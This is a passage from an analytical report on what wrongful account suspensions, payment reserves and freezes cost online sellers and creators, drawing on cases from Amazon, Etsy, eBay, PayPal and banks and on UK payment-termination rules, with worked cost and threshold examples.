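Several sellers told Weigel that they each lost over $1 million in sales while looking for someone at Amazon to explain the suspension. If they kept a quarter of their revenue after paying for goods and fees, like the shop in the table, each lost at least $250,000 in income. Weigel also pointed out that a seller's position in Amazon's search results, which is in effect their brand, falls throughout a suspension.

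Some sellers spend heavily to avoid suspension. One paid $60,000 for a programme that gave access to Amazon's support staff, according to Vice's *Amazon Is Now a ‘Para-State’ Governing Global Commerce, Researcher Says*. Sellers can bear this cost even in a year when Amazon doesn't suspend them, so a count of suspended accounts won't include it. Amazon told Vice that the study did not reflect the experiences of all its sellers.

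In a survey for the *Voice of the Amazon Seller Report* by SmartScout, which sells software to Amazon sellers, 35% of respondents said Amazon had suspended them at some point. The share was highest among those with annual sales of $100,000 to $1 million, a range that includes the shop in the table. The 35% includes sellers who deserved to be suspended and leaves out anyone who gave up selling after a suspension.

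### What a lost reputation is worth

A suspended seller usually loses sales, ranking and access to stock all at once, so it is hard to tell how much each loss costs. Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, studied a case in which sellers lost their ratings but could keep trading. In 2014 and 2015, two websites, Agora and Evolution, handled more than 90% of the online trade in illegal drugs. Both had listings and seller ratings much like Amazon's. In March 2015, Evolution's administrators closed the site without warning and took an estimated $34 million of their users' bitcoin. About a tenth of its sellers moved to Agora, where they had to open new accounts without ratings.

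Sellers on these sites publish an encryption key so buyers can send their delivery addresses privately. Each key is unique, which let Eschenbaum and Liebert recognise the same seller on both sites. They compared what a seller charged for the same quantity of the same drug before and after the move, adjusting for price changes across the market. Evolution closed because of its administrators' theft, not anything the sellers had done, so the loss of ratings is the most likely reason for any fall in the prices of sellers who moved.

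The sellers' prices fell gradually and were up to 9% lower after seven to nine weeks. The difference had disappeared by week 13, about the time it takes a new seller to build a high rating. The pace of sales didn't noticeably change. On average, each seller lost $4,800 in revenue. This figure relies on rough sales estimates because Agora published sales only in broad ranges. Counting each review as one sale gives $2,900, which is probably too low because not every buyer leaves a review.

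The loss was modest compared with what a suspended shop loses. If the shop in the table had to charge 9% less for 12 weeks, it would lose about $7,500 in profit, somewhat less than the $11,250 listed in the table for slower sales during the recovery.

An Amazon seller would probably lose more. The drug sellers could reopen within days, whereas Amazon generally doesn't let a suspended seller open another account. The sellers who moved also had unusually good ratings beforehand, and the study can't measure what the other nine-tenths lost, some of whom may have gone out of business. Eschenbaum and Liebert think their results probably understate the cost of exclusion from a market where sellers aren't anonymous.

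Recovery could also take longer on a legal site. The drug sellers collected about 210 reviews each in 12 weeks. A craft shop that gets five reviews a week would need almost ten months to match that.

But ratings may matter more in an illegal market, because a cheated buyer can't sue or ask a bank for the money back. Many earlier studies of legal sites found that ratings had only a small effect on prices. The darknet study is therefore good evidence that losing a rating costs a seller money even when the goods haven't changed, but its dollar figures are a poor estimate of what an Amazon seller would lose.

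### Amazon's removals in 2021

In 2021, Amazon removed many Chinese sellers, mostly for paying for reviews. Estimates of the number vary widely. In September, an Amazon vice president put the total at 600 brands and 3,000 accounts, according to Caixin's *Amazon Kicks Out 600 Chinese Brands for Fake Reviews* (2021). Yicai Global's *Shenzhen Gov’t to Support E-Commerce Firms After Amazon Blocks Chinese Sellers* reported that Amazon had shut more than 10,000 stores and affected the accounts of at least 50,000 vendors. Weigel's figure was 75,000 accounts.

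Deng reported in *‘Made in China, sold on Amazon’ merchants scramble to minimise losses* that a Shenzhen trade association put the industry's loss at more than 100 billion yuan ($15.4 billion), and that Amazon had closed more than 50,000 shops. The average loss would then be about $308,000 per shop. Using Amazon's count of 3,000 accounts, the average would be more than $5 million per account.

The second average is hard to believe. Caixin's *Chinese Sellers Cry Politics in Amazon Ban Over Fake Reviews* (2021) reported that nearly 300 of the accounts suspended by early July had combined sales of more than $1 billion a year, or roughly $3.4 million each. This group included some very large sellers, so the average suspended account probably sold less. Either Amazon's count left out most of the affected accounts or the association's total was much too high. Many of the merchants wanted help from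 the Chinese government, which gave the association a reason to choose a large number. It is also unclear whether the total refers to sales, profit or stock.

Even an accurate total would not give the cost of wrong suspensions, because Amazon had good reason to suspend many of these sellers. One large company, Sunvalley, disclosed that Amazon had suspended three of its brands for offering gift cards to customers who wrote positive reviews. Weigel told Vice that the crackdown also caught people who didn't understand what they had done wrong, including friends and relatives of sellers accused of faking reviews. Some sellers bought fake reviews for a competitor to get it suspended. Nobody has published what share of the sellers Amazon removed were innocent.

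Another company, Youkeshu, said Amazon had frozen more than 130 million yuan (about $20 million) of its money when it closed 340 of the company's shops. Even if the platform eventually pays out the frozen money, the seller may be unable to pay her suppliers in the meantime.

### What creators lose

Research on creators includes even less about money. *The emotional and financial impact of de-platforming on creators at the margins* (Are and Briggs, 2023) surveyed 123 people who had lost accounts or posts on Instagram and TikTok, and 41 of them described their experiences in detail. The survey reached them through Are's own social media following and a news site for the adult industry, so many were sex workers.

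One creator surveyed had earned more than 8,000 a month (the currency isn't clear) from the subscription site OnlyFans, and now felt lucky to make more than 3,000, a fall of about 60%. A photographer's income dropped from several thousand a month to almost nothing, partly because of the pandemic. These answers show how severe the losses can be, but they can't be used to estimate the average loss, because creators who lost little have less reason to fill in a survey. Some of the removals may also have been correct under the platforms' rules on nudity.

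The first creator found her OnlyFans subscribers through a different platform. When her account there disappeared, her OnlyFans income fell too, even though OnlyFans had not suspended her. She had at least two sources of income, but one depended on the other.

Most larger studies have not measured income. Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, surveyed 627 TikTok users in the UK about removed and hidden posts. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) examined 165 bans of 101 influencers, comparing those already banned with those banned later. A year after a ban, Google searches for the influencer were down by about 63% and views of their Wikipedia page by about 43%. A creator who relies on advertising or sponsorship would presumably lose income when attention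 falls this much, but these influencers were prominent and had broken rules, and some may have kept a loyal paying audience.

Advertising income is difficult to measure from outside a platform. *Conspiracy Brokers* (2022) recorded whether advertisements appeared during repeated visits to YouTube channels that promoted conspiracy theories. After an average of 1,059 visits per channel, 467 channels had shown advertisements and 348 had not. YouTube had probably cut off advertising on many of the 348, although some may have been too small to qualify for it. The researchers could not see what any of these channels had previously earned.

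*Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube* (2022) points out that losing advertising income would probably have only a minimal effect on a channel that already supports itself through other means, such as donations on Patreon. But if YouTube terminates the channel, the creator also loses the place where she asks for donations.

Losing the same number of views also costs creators very different amounts in different countries. *Decolonial Discourse in Postcolonial Contexts* (Das and Semaan, 2026) cites reported payments per thousand advertising impressions of $0.52 in Bangladesh and about $12 in the United States. At those rates, losing 100,000 impressions would cost a creator $52 in Bangladesh and about $1,200 in the US. A platform that weighed its errors only in dollars would take much less care to avoid wrongly suspending the Bangladeshi creator, even if both creators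 were losing a month's rent.

### How much the largest channel brings in

To argue that sellers have plenty of alternatives, the Disruptive Competition Project cited a survey from an organisation with a stake in the argument. The Connected Commerce Council published the results jointly with the Data Catalyst Institute and announced them in *New Report Shows Retail Choices and Competition Fuel American Small Business Success* (2025). The Council presents itself as a voice for small businesses, but Politico and CNBC found that Amazon and Google had been funding it, according to Techdirt's *Amazon, Google Busted Faking Small Business Opposition To Antitrust Reform*.

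Google still funds the Connected Commerce Council, according to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025). The Markup also found that Google had emailed small businesses to rally them against a California privacy bill, using a petition in the Council's name. The Council has since used the seller survey to dispute the FTC's case against Amazon. The Disruptive Competition Project cited the survey without naming the Council.

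The answers may still be true, but the announcement doesn't include the share of a seller's income that comes from her biggest marketplace, and the cost of a suspension depends largely on that share.

Suppose two shops have the same finances as the shop in the table, and each sells on four marketplaces, the survey's average for marketplace users. The first makes a quarter of its sales on each, while the second makes 91% on Amazon and 3% on each of the others. If Amazon suspends both, the first still has $5,625 a month after goods and fees, which covers the assistant's pay and the interest and leaves the owner $2,125. The second has $675 and falls $2,825 short of those bills. A survey that recorded only the number of marketplaces would not show this difference.

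Most of the people Weigel interviewed made more than 90% of their revenue on Amazon, and the least dependent one she recalled made over 60%. They had generally built their businesses around Amazon from the start, so small retailers as a whole are probably less dependent on it.

Small Business Majority's *Small businesses face obstacles, opportunities growing online presence* reports a survey of a wider range of firms. Of those that used e-commerce platforms, 52% made between a quarter and three-quarters of their sales through one. But the survey counted a shop on the firm's own website as an e-commerce platform, which Amazon can't suspend. The survey also took place during the pandemic, when many physical shops were closed, so it may exaggerate how much firms depend on online sales now.

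SmartScout's survey suggests that dependence on Amazon matters even to big sellers. Sellers with more than $5 million in sales worried less about suspension than small ones did, apparently because they sold in more places, but large sellers whose main channel was Amazon worried more than average.

### What missed bad actors cost

A missed bad actor can harm buyers, brands and honest competitors. American consumers reported losing more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the FTC, and many victims never report their losses. Investment scams made up $5.7 billion of the reported total and impostor scams nearly $3 billion, which leaves less than $4 billion for everything else, including online shopping. Some of the investment scams began with an advertisement on a social platform, so missing a fraudulent advertiser can do far more damage than missing a shop that never ships its orders.

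The EU's Intellectual Property Office estimated in 2024 that counterfeits cost makers of clothing, cosmetics and toys in the EU about €16 billion a year in lost sales. Toy makers lost about €1 billion, or 8.7% of their sales. The estimate includes fakes sold in street markets and physical shops, which no online platform could have stopped. Like the figures from suspended sellers, it measures lost sales rather than lost profit.

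In simulations of Amazon's market by Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025), fake reviews led people to buy worse products, moved sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones, and in the end also harmed the platform. *Misinformation and Mistrust* bases these results on a model of how customers use reviews and on data about roughly 1,500 products whose sellers had looked for fake reviews in private Facebook groups.

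Fake reviews also make buyers trust all reviews less. Gandhi and colleagues found that this mistrust did buyers relatively little harm, because sellers who can't rely on good ratings have to compete more on price. Part of what buyers gain from lower prices comes out of the income of honest sellers, who are also the people harmed by wrong suspensions. A figure for buyers' losses alone would therefore miss part of the cost of a missed bad actor.

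Unsafe products can cause harm that a refund can't repair. In July 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission held Amazon responsible for more than 400,000 hazardous items that other companies had sold through its warehouses and delivery service. The items included carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound an alarm and hairdryers without protection against electrocution.

These totals don't include the number of accounts that caused the harm, so they don't show the cost of missing one bad account. The threshold in the marketplace example stays at about 0.80 if 100,000 bad accounts caused $1 billion in losses, an average of $10,000 each, but rises to about 0.98 if a million accounts caused the same losses, an average of $1,000 each.

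### Why the two totals can't simply be compared

The cost formula uses the harm done by a single error of each kind. Comparing billions of dollars in fraud with the total losses of suspended sellers doesn't show which group to protect, because each total also depends on how many errors platforms already make.

The two errors can also spread losses differently. A wrong suspension might take $40,000 from one family, while a missed fraudster takes $100 from each of 400 buyers. Economists often assume that losing a given percentage of your money hurts about equally whether you are rich or poor. If that is true, and every family involved has $60,000 to live on for the year, the single large loss is about 1.6 times as bad as the 400 small ones combined (ln 3 is about 1.10, and 400 × ln(60,000/59,900) is about 0.67), although a platform that only adds up dollars would treat them as equal.

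Refunds complicate the comparison further. A defrauded buyer who gets her $100 back loses little except time, but the platform or bank that refunded her loses $100 unless it can recover the money from the fraudster. Adding buyers' reported losses to platforms' spending on refunds would count that $100 twice, while ignoring refunded losses would make fraud appear to cost almost nothing. A suspended seller is rarely reimbursed for lost sales, though some of those sales go to her competitors.

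Injuries can outweigh these other costs. When US transport officials decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost, they value preventing one death at more than $13 million. If one in every 1,000 missed charger shops causes a death, that adds about $13,000 to the average cost of missing one, and the threshold in the example falls from 0.80 to about 0.64. If one in 100 does, the threshold falls to about 0.22. For a shop that sells greeting cards, the chance of a death is practically zero, so the threshold doesn't change.

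### What data would settle the ratio

Platforms could measure much of what a wrong suspension costs by comparing a year of sales for honest sellers whose risk scores fell just above the suspension threshold with a year of sales for honest sellers just below it. Reviewers would first have to identify the honest sellers in each group. The comparison should include shops that never reopened, since leaving them out would repeat the main weakness of the darknet study.

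A marketplace can't see what its sellers earn elsewhere, so it would also have to ask them what share of their income it provides and what they spent on appeals. A sample of 1,000 suspended sellers would probably be enough. If their losses averaged $40,000 with a standard deviation of $100,000, the margin of error would be about $6,000. The threshold in the example would then be within about three percentage points of 0.80, provided a missed bad actor does cost $10,000.

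To estimate what missed bad actors cost, a platform could start with the accounts it eventually caught. It knows how long each account traded and how much it refunded to buyers, and it could ask a sample of buyers how much they never got back. Dividing the total loss by the number of days the accounts traded would give the average cost of each extra day, which the platform needs when deciding whether to leave an account open during an inquiry. This estimate would omit the accounts the platform never caught. Keeping a small random group of flagged accounts open would reveal some of them, but not those the system never flagged.

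Deaths and serious injuries are too rare for this method. If one charger shop in 1,000 causes a death, a sample of 1,000 shops has about a 37% chance of including no such shop, and the platform might conclude that the chargers were safe. It would learn more by buying chargers from randomly chosen shops and testing them in a laboratory. Hospital records could also help if they named the seller, but they usually identify only the type of product.

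## When payment firms freeze the money

A platform that suspends a shop often keeps the shop's recent takings too, and payment firms sometimes hold back money from shops that are still open. This can look like theft to a seller who has already posted the goods, but the money may be the payment firm's only protection if buyers want refunds and the seller can't pay them.

### Who pays when a seller disappears

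When a customer pays a shop by card, her bank sends the money to the shop's acquirer, the firm that handles its card payments. The acquirer passes the money on to the shop within a few days. If the goods never arrive, the customer can ask her bank to reverse the payment (a chargeback). The bank takes the money back from the acquirer, which must recover it from the shop. If the shop has closed, the acquirer loses the money. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review into the supply of card-acquiring services* (2021) lists "taking the credit risk of merchant failure" among the things an acquirer does for a shop.

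Buyers can dispute a card payment long after making it. According to Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language* (2021), a buyer whose goods never came because the merchant went bankrupt generally had 120 days from the last expected delivery date to dispute the payment, but no more than 540 days from the payment itself. The payment firm Adyen gives the same two limits for Visa and Mastercard. If a carpenter takes £2,000 in January for a table due on 30 June, the buyer can dispute the payment until 28 October, by which time the carpenter has probably spent the money.

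How much the firm could lose depends on the shop. Suppose an honest shop sells £10,000 a month and its orders take ten days to arrive. If it closed, buyers would be waiting for about £3,300 of goods. Another £40,000 of delivered orders would still be inside the 120 days, and if 1% of that led to refunds, it would add £400, making the likely loss about £3,700. If the shop is a fraud that has never sent anything, up to £40,000 is at risk, although some buyers would have complained long before the total got that high.

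### Delays, reserves, freezes and closures

Sellers tend to call all of these "holds", but they have very different effects:

| | What the seller can't use | When she gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed payout | The takings from each sale | At a set point, such as a week after delivery |
| Reserve | Part of each sale, or a fixed sum | After a set period |
| Freeze | The whole balance, including old takings | Often no date |
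| Closure | The account, and sometimes the balance | The balance may follow months later |

By default, Amazon delays payouts until seven days after delivery. In Amazon's example, a seller who makes a sale on 1 January can withdraw the money from 14 January. Sixteen percent of small firms using Amazon told the Federation of Small Businesses that they waited more than a month for their money, according to Start Up Donut's *Calls for small ecommerce firms to get more protection online*.

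PayPal's most common reserve is a rolling one. PayPal's *The why and what of account reserves* gives an example in which the company holds 10% of each day's takings for 90 days, so the seller gets the first day's 10% on day 91. If the seller goes out of business, PayPal uses the reserve to pay for reversals. PayPal's *What are reserves?* tells sellers that "the money is still yours", which is true, but they can't use it to pay suppliers until PayPal releases it.

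### A shop on Etsy's 2023 terms

In the summer of 2023, Etsy told hundreds of small businesses that it would hold 75% of their takings for 45 days, according to the BBC's *Etsy accused of 'destroying' sellers by withholding money*. Take the shop that sells £10,000 a month, and suppose its materials, postage and fees come to 60% of sales. In 45 days it sells £15,000 of goods and pays £9,000 in costs. It receives £3,750, so it is £5,250 short, while Etsy holds £11,250 that belongs to the shop. (Etsy took its fees out of the remaining 25%, as Quartz reported, so even less would reach the shop's bank account. The fees are already part of the £9,000, so the shortfall is the same.)

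On day 46 the first day's money arrives, and from then on the shop takes in as much each day as it would have without the reserve. If the owner takes nothing for herself, the shop needs about 39 more days to make up the £5,250. If she needs £2,000 a month to live on, the shop is £8,250 short on day 45 and takes about four more months to recover.

In general, if *k* is the share of sales that goes on costs and *q* is the share held back, the shortfall when the first money comes back is

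sales during the holding period × (*k* + *q* − 1)

If *k* and *q* add up to less than 1, the shop can pay its costs out of what it still receives. A 10% reserve would be a nuisance to this shop, while a 75% reserve could close it. Any shortfall grows with sales. Etsy lists a sudden sharp rise in orders as a reason for a reserve, so a shop may lose access to its money in the month when it must buy the most stock.

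For many orders, 45 days was the maximum wait. Etsy said in a post to sellers that it released the money once tracking showed an order was on its way, and that on average in 2022 the money from most reserved orders became available within two weeks of the order. If the shop got all its reserved money after two weeks, it would be short by only about £1,600. But a greeting card sent with an ordinary stamp has no tracking, and a made-to-order table may take weeks to make before it ships.

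Rachel Collyer, who sells ceramics, told the BBC that Etsy gave her a few hours' notice and that she couldn't afford clay or glazes while it held £899 of her money. Dan, a furniture maker, said Etsy was holding about £7,000, and that he and his partner were living on credit cards and family loans. Joanna, who sold bespoke underwear, cancelled her orders and temporarily closed her shop after learning that her reserve would last 90 days. Etsy then lifted the reserve without explaining why.

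These reserves could also prolong themselves. Etsy's reasons for imposing one include late shipping and a recent rise in refunds. If a reserve leaves a potter unable to buy clay, she will have to ship late or cancel orders and refund them. Either makes her look riskier to the software than she did before the reserve. Etsy exempts its Star Sellers, but a shop in this position would struggle to qualify.

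Etsy told the BBC that most sellers get their money when they make a sale, and that reserves keep the marketplace safe. Other platforms held back much less. The BBC put Amazon's reserve for established sellers at around 3%, though Amazon also holds sellers' money for a time after delivery. On 1 August 2023, while sellers were organising a boycott, Etsy's head of payments promised to hold a substantially smaller percentage for the "vast majority" of sellers, but didn't say how much smaller.

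Since October 2025, Etsy's terms have also let it place holds on any accounts it "determines are related" to a risky one (Morton, 2025, *Etsy Payments Policy Update October 2025*). If Etsy links two shops by mistake, the second can lose access to its sales income because of refunds at the first.

### eBay's holds until delivery

eBay has delayed payouts for some sellers until after the buyer receives the goods. Sellers began to notice this in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Morton, in *eBay Quietly Updates Policies, Retroactively Covering Controversial Payment Hold Changes*. A notice that the trade journalist Steiner published in September 2025 promised one seller his money within 72 hours of confirmed delivery. Customer service told him that the policy would cover every seller, which eBay's community staff contradicted.

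Many of these holds began and ended without explanation. Sellers quoted by Morton in *Is eBay Quietly Backtracking On Payment Policy Delaying Some Seller Funds* got their normal payouts back after six months or a year, without any message from eBay. One seller, whose payouts returned to normal almost exactly a year after the hold started, suspected that a trigger on the account had expired, which would mean that a year of good deliveries had made no difference.

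One of these cases, *DRN-5277696*, reached the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms. A small company complained that since October 2024, eBay's payment arm had been holding its payouts until delivery. The director had put in his own money to keep the company going. eBay had promised in its terms to send a notification, but the company learned of the hold from a message on a payment screen after a sale.

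The ombudsman rejected the complaint in 2025. He agreed that the screen message wasn't a proper notification, but thought this made no material difference because the company could have avoided the hold only by selling elsewhere. That seems to overlook the other uses of a warning. A company that knows its payouts are about to stop can delay ordering stock or arrange an overdraft, even if it can't prevent the hold.

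His argument about the hold itself was stronger, since it would cover refunds and release the company's money the day after confirmed delivery. The case is also evidence about whether secrecy is needed to prevent fraud. During the inquiry, the ombudsman's investigator gave the director all of eBay's risk information, most of which came from Companies House, the public register of companies. eBay could presumably have told him this at the start without helping any fraudster.

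A seller can also face a hold after she is cleared. eBay holds the money from each sale for 30 days after it lifts a suspension, while it checks that the goods have arrived. This makes sense for a seller who used to ship late, but if eBay suspended her by mistake, the hold delays her income again just as she is trying to restock.

### PayPal's long holds

PayPal's terms have long allowed it to hold a seller's balance for up to 180 days after limiting or closing her account. The length has a reason, since buyers also have 180 days to open a dispute with PayPal. But few buyers wait that long, and PayPal may hold an honest seller's entire balance to cover a few late refunds.

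Customers have fought PayPal over frozen money since its early years. In *Comb v. PayPal* (2002), PayPal tried to send such a dispute to private arbitration. A federal court in California refused to enforce the arbitration clause, partly because PayPal could control the disputed money indefinitely while the customer sought a decision. PayPal agreed in 2004 to pay $9.25 million to settle the litigation.

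In a lawsuit filed in January 2022, three users alleged that PayPal had frozen their accounts without a proper explanation and then, after 180 days, kept the money as damages for breaches of its rules. One of them lost more than $170,000. A firm that holds money to cover refunds should return whatever it doesn't need. If it keeps the rest, it is fining the seller and profiting from its own decision that the seller broke the rules.

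### Why banks say so little

Kyle Horn, who runs a precious-metals business in San Diego, lost access to about $50,000 when Bank of America suddenly closed his account. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, October 2026) reported that eighteen months later he still didn't have the money and was suing the bank. Horn said the closure had almost ruined his business.

Interest on $50,000 would badly understate a loss like this. A dealer who turns over $50,000 of stock once a month at a 3% margin earns $27,000 in 18 months. A dealer with little other cash may also have to turn customers away.

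Gold is easy to move and resell, so banks treat people who deal in it as a high risk for money laundering. Bank of America may have had good reason to be suspicious of the account. But banks also have a strong incentive to act on weak suspicions, because the penalties for failing to stop money laundering are far larger than any they face for closing an honest shop's account. In 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay US authorities about $3 billion over such failures.

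Banks also have a legal reason for silence that marketplaces usually lack. They must report suspicious transactions to the authorities, and US law forbids them to tell the customer about such a report. In the UK, an employee who tells a customer about a report can go to prison for up to two years if doing so is likely to harm an investigation.

These laws stop a bank from revealing the report, but not from giving other reasons for closing an account. If the owner never sent her financial records, for example, the bank can tell her that's why it closed the account. But if banks explained every closure except those involving a report, customers who got no explanation could infer that there was one. Refusing to explain any closure avoids this, but leaves thousands of innocent customers without a reason. This problem doesn't justify silence from a payment firm that is only worried about refunds.

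In the UK, the law at least limits how long a report alone can block a payment. The National Crime Agency has seven working days to object. If it objects, the bank must wait another 31 days, which a court can extend by up to 186 more. The total can reach roughly seven and a half months, less than half the time Horn has waited. After that, the police need a court order to keep the account frozen.

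### Ninety days' notice in the UK

Large British banks closed more than 140,000 business accounts in a year, about 2.7% of the total, according to figures the House of Commons Treasury Committee published in 2024. Many were probably dormant, and others belonged to criminals. But if even one closure in 100 was a mistake, about 1,400 businesses wrongly lost their accounts.

Customers who opened their accounts recently have better protection. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) requires providers to give at least 90 days' notice before ending an open-ended contract signed on or after 28 April 2026. The provider must explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them, and tell the customer how to complain. The rules cover online payment processors as well as banks, according to DLA Piper's *Terminating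 payment services* (2025).

Under older contracts, the provider still has to give only two months' notice and no reason. A shop that has used the same bank since 2015 has weaker rights than one that opened its account last month. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) says that two months is too short for some businesses to find another provider. It also says that customers can waive these rights unless they are consumers, charities or micro-enterprises (fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets).

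The provider doesn't have to give any notice at all in these cases:

- It can't complete the identity and background checks that money-laundering law requires.
- It has reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody has used, is using or will use the service in connection with a serious crime.
- It reasonably believes that the customer probably committed an offence while supplying goods or services, and used the account in connection with it.
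- Immigration law requires it to close the account, or a regulator or minister orders it to end the contract.

The provider can skip the 90 days' notice if the customer has harassed its staff or got the account only by giving false information, but it must still send its reasons without delay. Any conflicting legal duty, including the duty to keep a report secret, overrides the notice rules.

The serious-crime exception is the most likely to affect an honest seller. The Treasury first wanted providers to have a reasonable belief that a crime was involved, but lowered this to reasonable grounds for suspicion after firms objected that belief was too hard to establish. The list of serious crimes includes selling counterfeit goods, so a payment firm that receives a brand's complaint about a reseller might think it has grounds to close her account without notice or reasons, even if the complaint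 is false. She could still argue to the ombudsman that an unchecked complaint doesn't amount to reasonable grounds.

The regulation also covers only the end of a contract. A firm that freezes a seller's balance but leaves the account formally open hasn't terminated the contract, so the 90 days never start. The freeze is a more urgent problem than termination for a shop that needs the money to buy stock.

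The better notices look cheap. The government expects them to cost providers £76.1 million over ten years, which is about £54 per closed business account if banks keep closing 140,000 a year. The figure would be lower if some of the cost is for personal accounts.

In the United States, the debate over account closures, or "debanking", has mostly been about politics. An August 2025 executive order told bank regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a reason to drop customers, and to look for banks that had turned people away over their beliefs or lawful business. That October, two regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed a rule that would stop their staff from pressing banks to close accounts on such grounds. Neither the order nor the proposed rule gives a shop a right to notice or an explanation when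 a bank's software wrongly flags its deposits as fraud.

### When a hold is the milder penalty

For the shop with £10,000 a month in sales and costs of 60%, the holds described so far would work out roughly like this (assuming that eBay's deliveries take five days and that the shop starts with no cash):

| Terms | Money tied up | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal's example, 10% for 90 days | £3,000 | None |
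| eBay, three days after delivery | £2,667 | £1,600 |
| Amazon's example, 13 days in all | £4,333 | £2,600 |
| Etsy in 2023, 75% for 45 days | £11,250 | £5,250 |
| Freeze of all new takings for 45 days | £15,000 | £9,000 |

A shop that can borrow will survive most payment freezes. Borrowing £5,250 for three months at 25% a year costs about £330, far less than even a short suspension would. During a freeze, the shop keeps its reviews, customers and place in the search results. Holding the money until delivery also works very well against a seller who takes orders for consoles they don't have.

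If the shop can't borrow, the same hold may be as bad as suspension, because the owner runs out of materials, stops taking orders and loses the sales. It can even be worse, because a shop under a reserve, unlike a suspended one, can still receive new orders and has to pay for materials and postage to fill them. If she fails to fill them, the bad reviews will remain after the reserve ends.

Small sellers are the least likely to have savings or a bank willing to lend. Karen Riddick, who sells on eight marketplaces and trains other sellers, says in the Office of the Small Business Commissioner's *Accessing your funds* (2025) that disrupted payouts often force small firms into emergency short-term borrowing. In one of her own cases, a marketplace stopped paying while it waited for an insurance document she had already sent, so the hold protected no buyers.

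A platform could offer the loan itself, in effect charging the seller interest to use her own money. In October 2025, the UK's Small Business Commissioner, who helps small firms get paid, introduced a voluntary pledge not to target sellers with loans while withholding their funds. Firms that sign also promise to give reasons promptly, as far as the law allows, review individual cases and offer a way to appeal. *Marketplace seller?*, from the Office of the Small Business Commissioner, lists eBay, PayPal, Stripe and Temu among the first to sign, but not Etsy or Amazon. The pledge doesn't limit the size or length of a hold, so a firm could keep 75% of a seller's funds for 45 days without breaking it.

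### Smaller holds with an end date

A better rule would tie the hold to the refunds buyers are likely to claim. For the example shop, that was about £3,700, a third of what would have been held under Etsy's 2023 terms. If the firm held the full price of each order until it arrived, then kept 1% for late refunds, the shop would be at worst £2,000 short, on day 10. By day 45 it would be about £2,500 ahead.

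This would give the firm less protection against a fraudster who posts empty boxes to get a delivery confirmation. Holding the money for a few more days after delivery, as Amazon does, gives buyers time to open the box. The firm could hold more from a new shop, or from one with several complaints, as long as it reduced the amount when the orders turned out to be genuine.

A suspended shop is a simpler case because it has stopped taking orders, so the amount at risk shrinks every week. Suppose the firm has frozen £10,000 of the example shop's money. After a month, all the goods have arrived and £30,000 of past sales are still within the 120-day dispute period. Even if buyers claimed refunds on 5% of those sales, the firm would need only £1,500. It could pay the shop £8,500 and hold the remaining £1,500 until the dispute period ends, but sellers often get nothing until then.

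Morton makes a similar distinction in her comments on H.R. 9799, which would generally limit holds to 30 days. She thinks the bill should treat money from completed sales separately from reserves for future refunds. A flat 30-day limit would be too long for money from completed sales and possibly too short for reserves, since card buyers usually have 120 days to dispute a payment.

Release dates would help even if firms held the same amounts. A seller who knows that £11,250 will arrive on 15 September, and not just that it is "under review", can show the date to a lender or ask a supplier for six weeks' credit. A firm that needs longer could postpone the date by giving a new reason, which would also force somebody to look at the file again.

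Paying out part of the money is harder when a bank suspects laundering, because the whole balance might be the proceeds of crime. But when a British court freezes an account at the request of the police, it can still let the owner withdraw money for reasonable living expenses or to carry on a trade. A potter whose payment firm is only worried about refunds has a much stronger case for being allowed enough money to buy clay.

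## Whether appeals repair the damage in time

Suspending accounts on weak evidence would be much easier to defend if honest sellers quickly got their accounts back. For that to happen, a seller has to be able to appeal, someone who can see the evidence has to decide it, and the decision has to arrive before she runs out of cash.

### How fast an appeal has to be

The example shop in the section on costs has $7,500 a month left after goods, postage and fees to pay an assistant, loan interest and the owner. It loses $250 for each day of suspension. If sales then take as long to recover as the suspension lasted, it loses another $125 for each day of recovery. The table leaves out spoiled stock and consultants' fees, and keeps the earlier figures of $500 for the platform's lost fees and $10,000 for a missed bad actor.

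| Time until the shop reopens | Seller's loss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $1,125 | 0.14 |
| 14 days | $5,250 | 0.37 |
| 65 days | $24,375 | 0.71 |
| 155 days | $58,125 | 0.85 |
| Never | $120,000 | 0.92 |

The first row supports suspending accounts on suspicion. A marketplace that reopened every honest shop within three days could reasonably suspend accounts at a 14% probability of wrongdoing.

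But how many sellers recover their accounts matters more than how quickly they do. In the earlier example about appeals, 40% of wrongly suspended sellers appealed and 80% of those won, so only 32% recovered their accounts. Even if that 32% waited only three days, the average loss per wrongly suspended seller would be about $82,000, and the threshold would be 0.89. If 95% recovered their accounts in three days, the threshold would be 0.43.

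Cash sets a harder limit. With $15,000 in the bank, the example shop can pay its bills for 60 days, or about 129 days if the owner takes nothing for herself.

The timing of a suspension can matter more than its length. A sellers' group quoted in Modern Retail's *‘I wish I could talk to a real person’* (2020) estimated that Amazon suspended at least 1,500 sellers over one weekend in October 2020 for supposedly running more than one account. Anisa Patel, who sells costumes and party decorations, lost her account eight days before Halloween. She said she had no second account, and Amazon seemed to have confused her with somebody whose email address also began with "ANI". Amazon warned that resolving the problem might take up to 90 days, and a delay that long would have made her miss Halloween, Thanksgiving and Christmas.

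Another seller suspended that weekend, Zain Shahzad, had opened an account years before, and Amazon had suspended it immediately. He spent a year trying to get a response, then gave up and opened a new account. Amazon suspended the new account because of the old one, which he had never used.

### Automated appeals

A fast appeal can also fail. Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, spent nine years building an Instagram business account. She lost it after she posted a video of herself with her daughter and Meta accused her of child sexual exploitation. She appealed within minutes and Meta refused, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026). Meta restored the account and apologised only after a journalist contacted the company.

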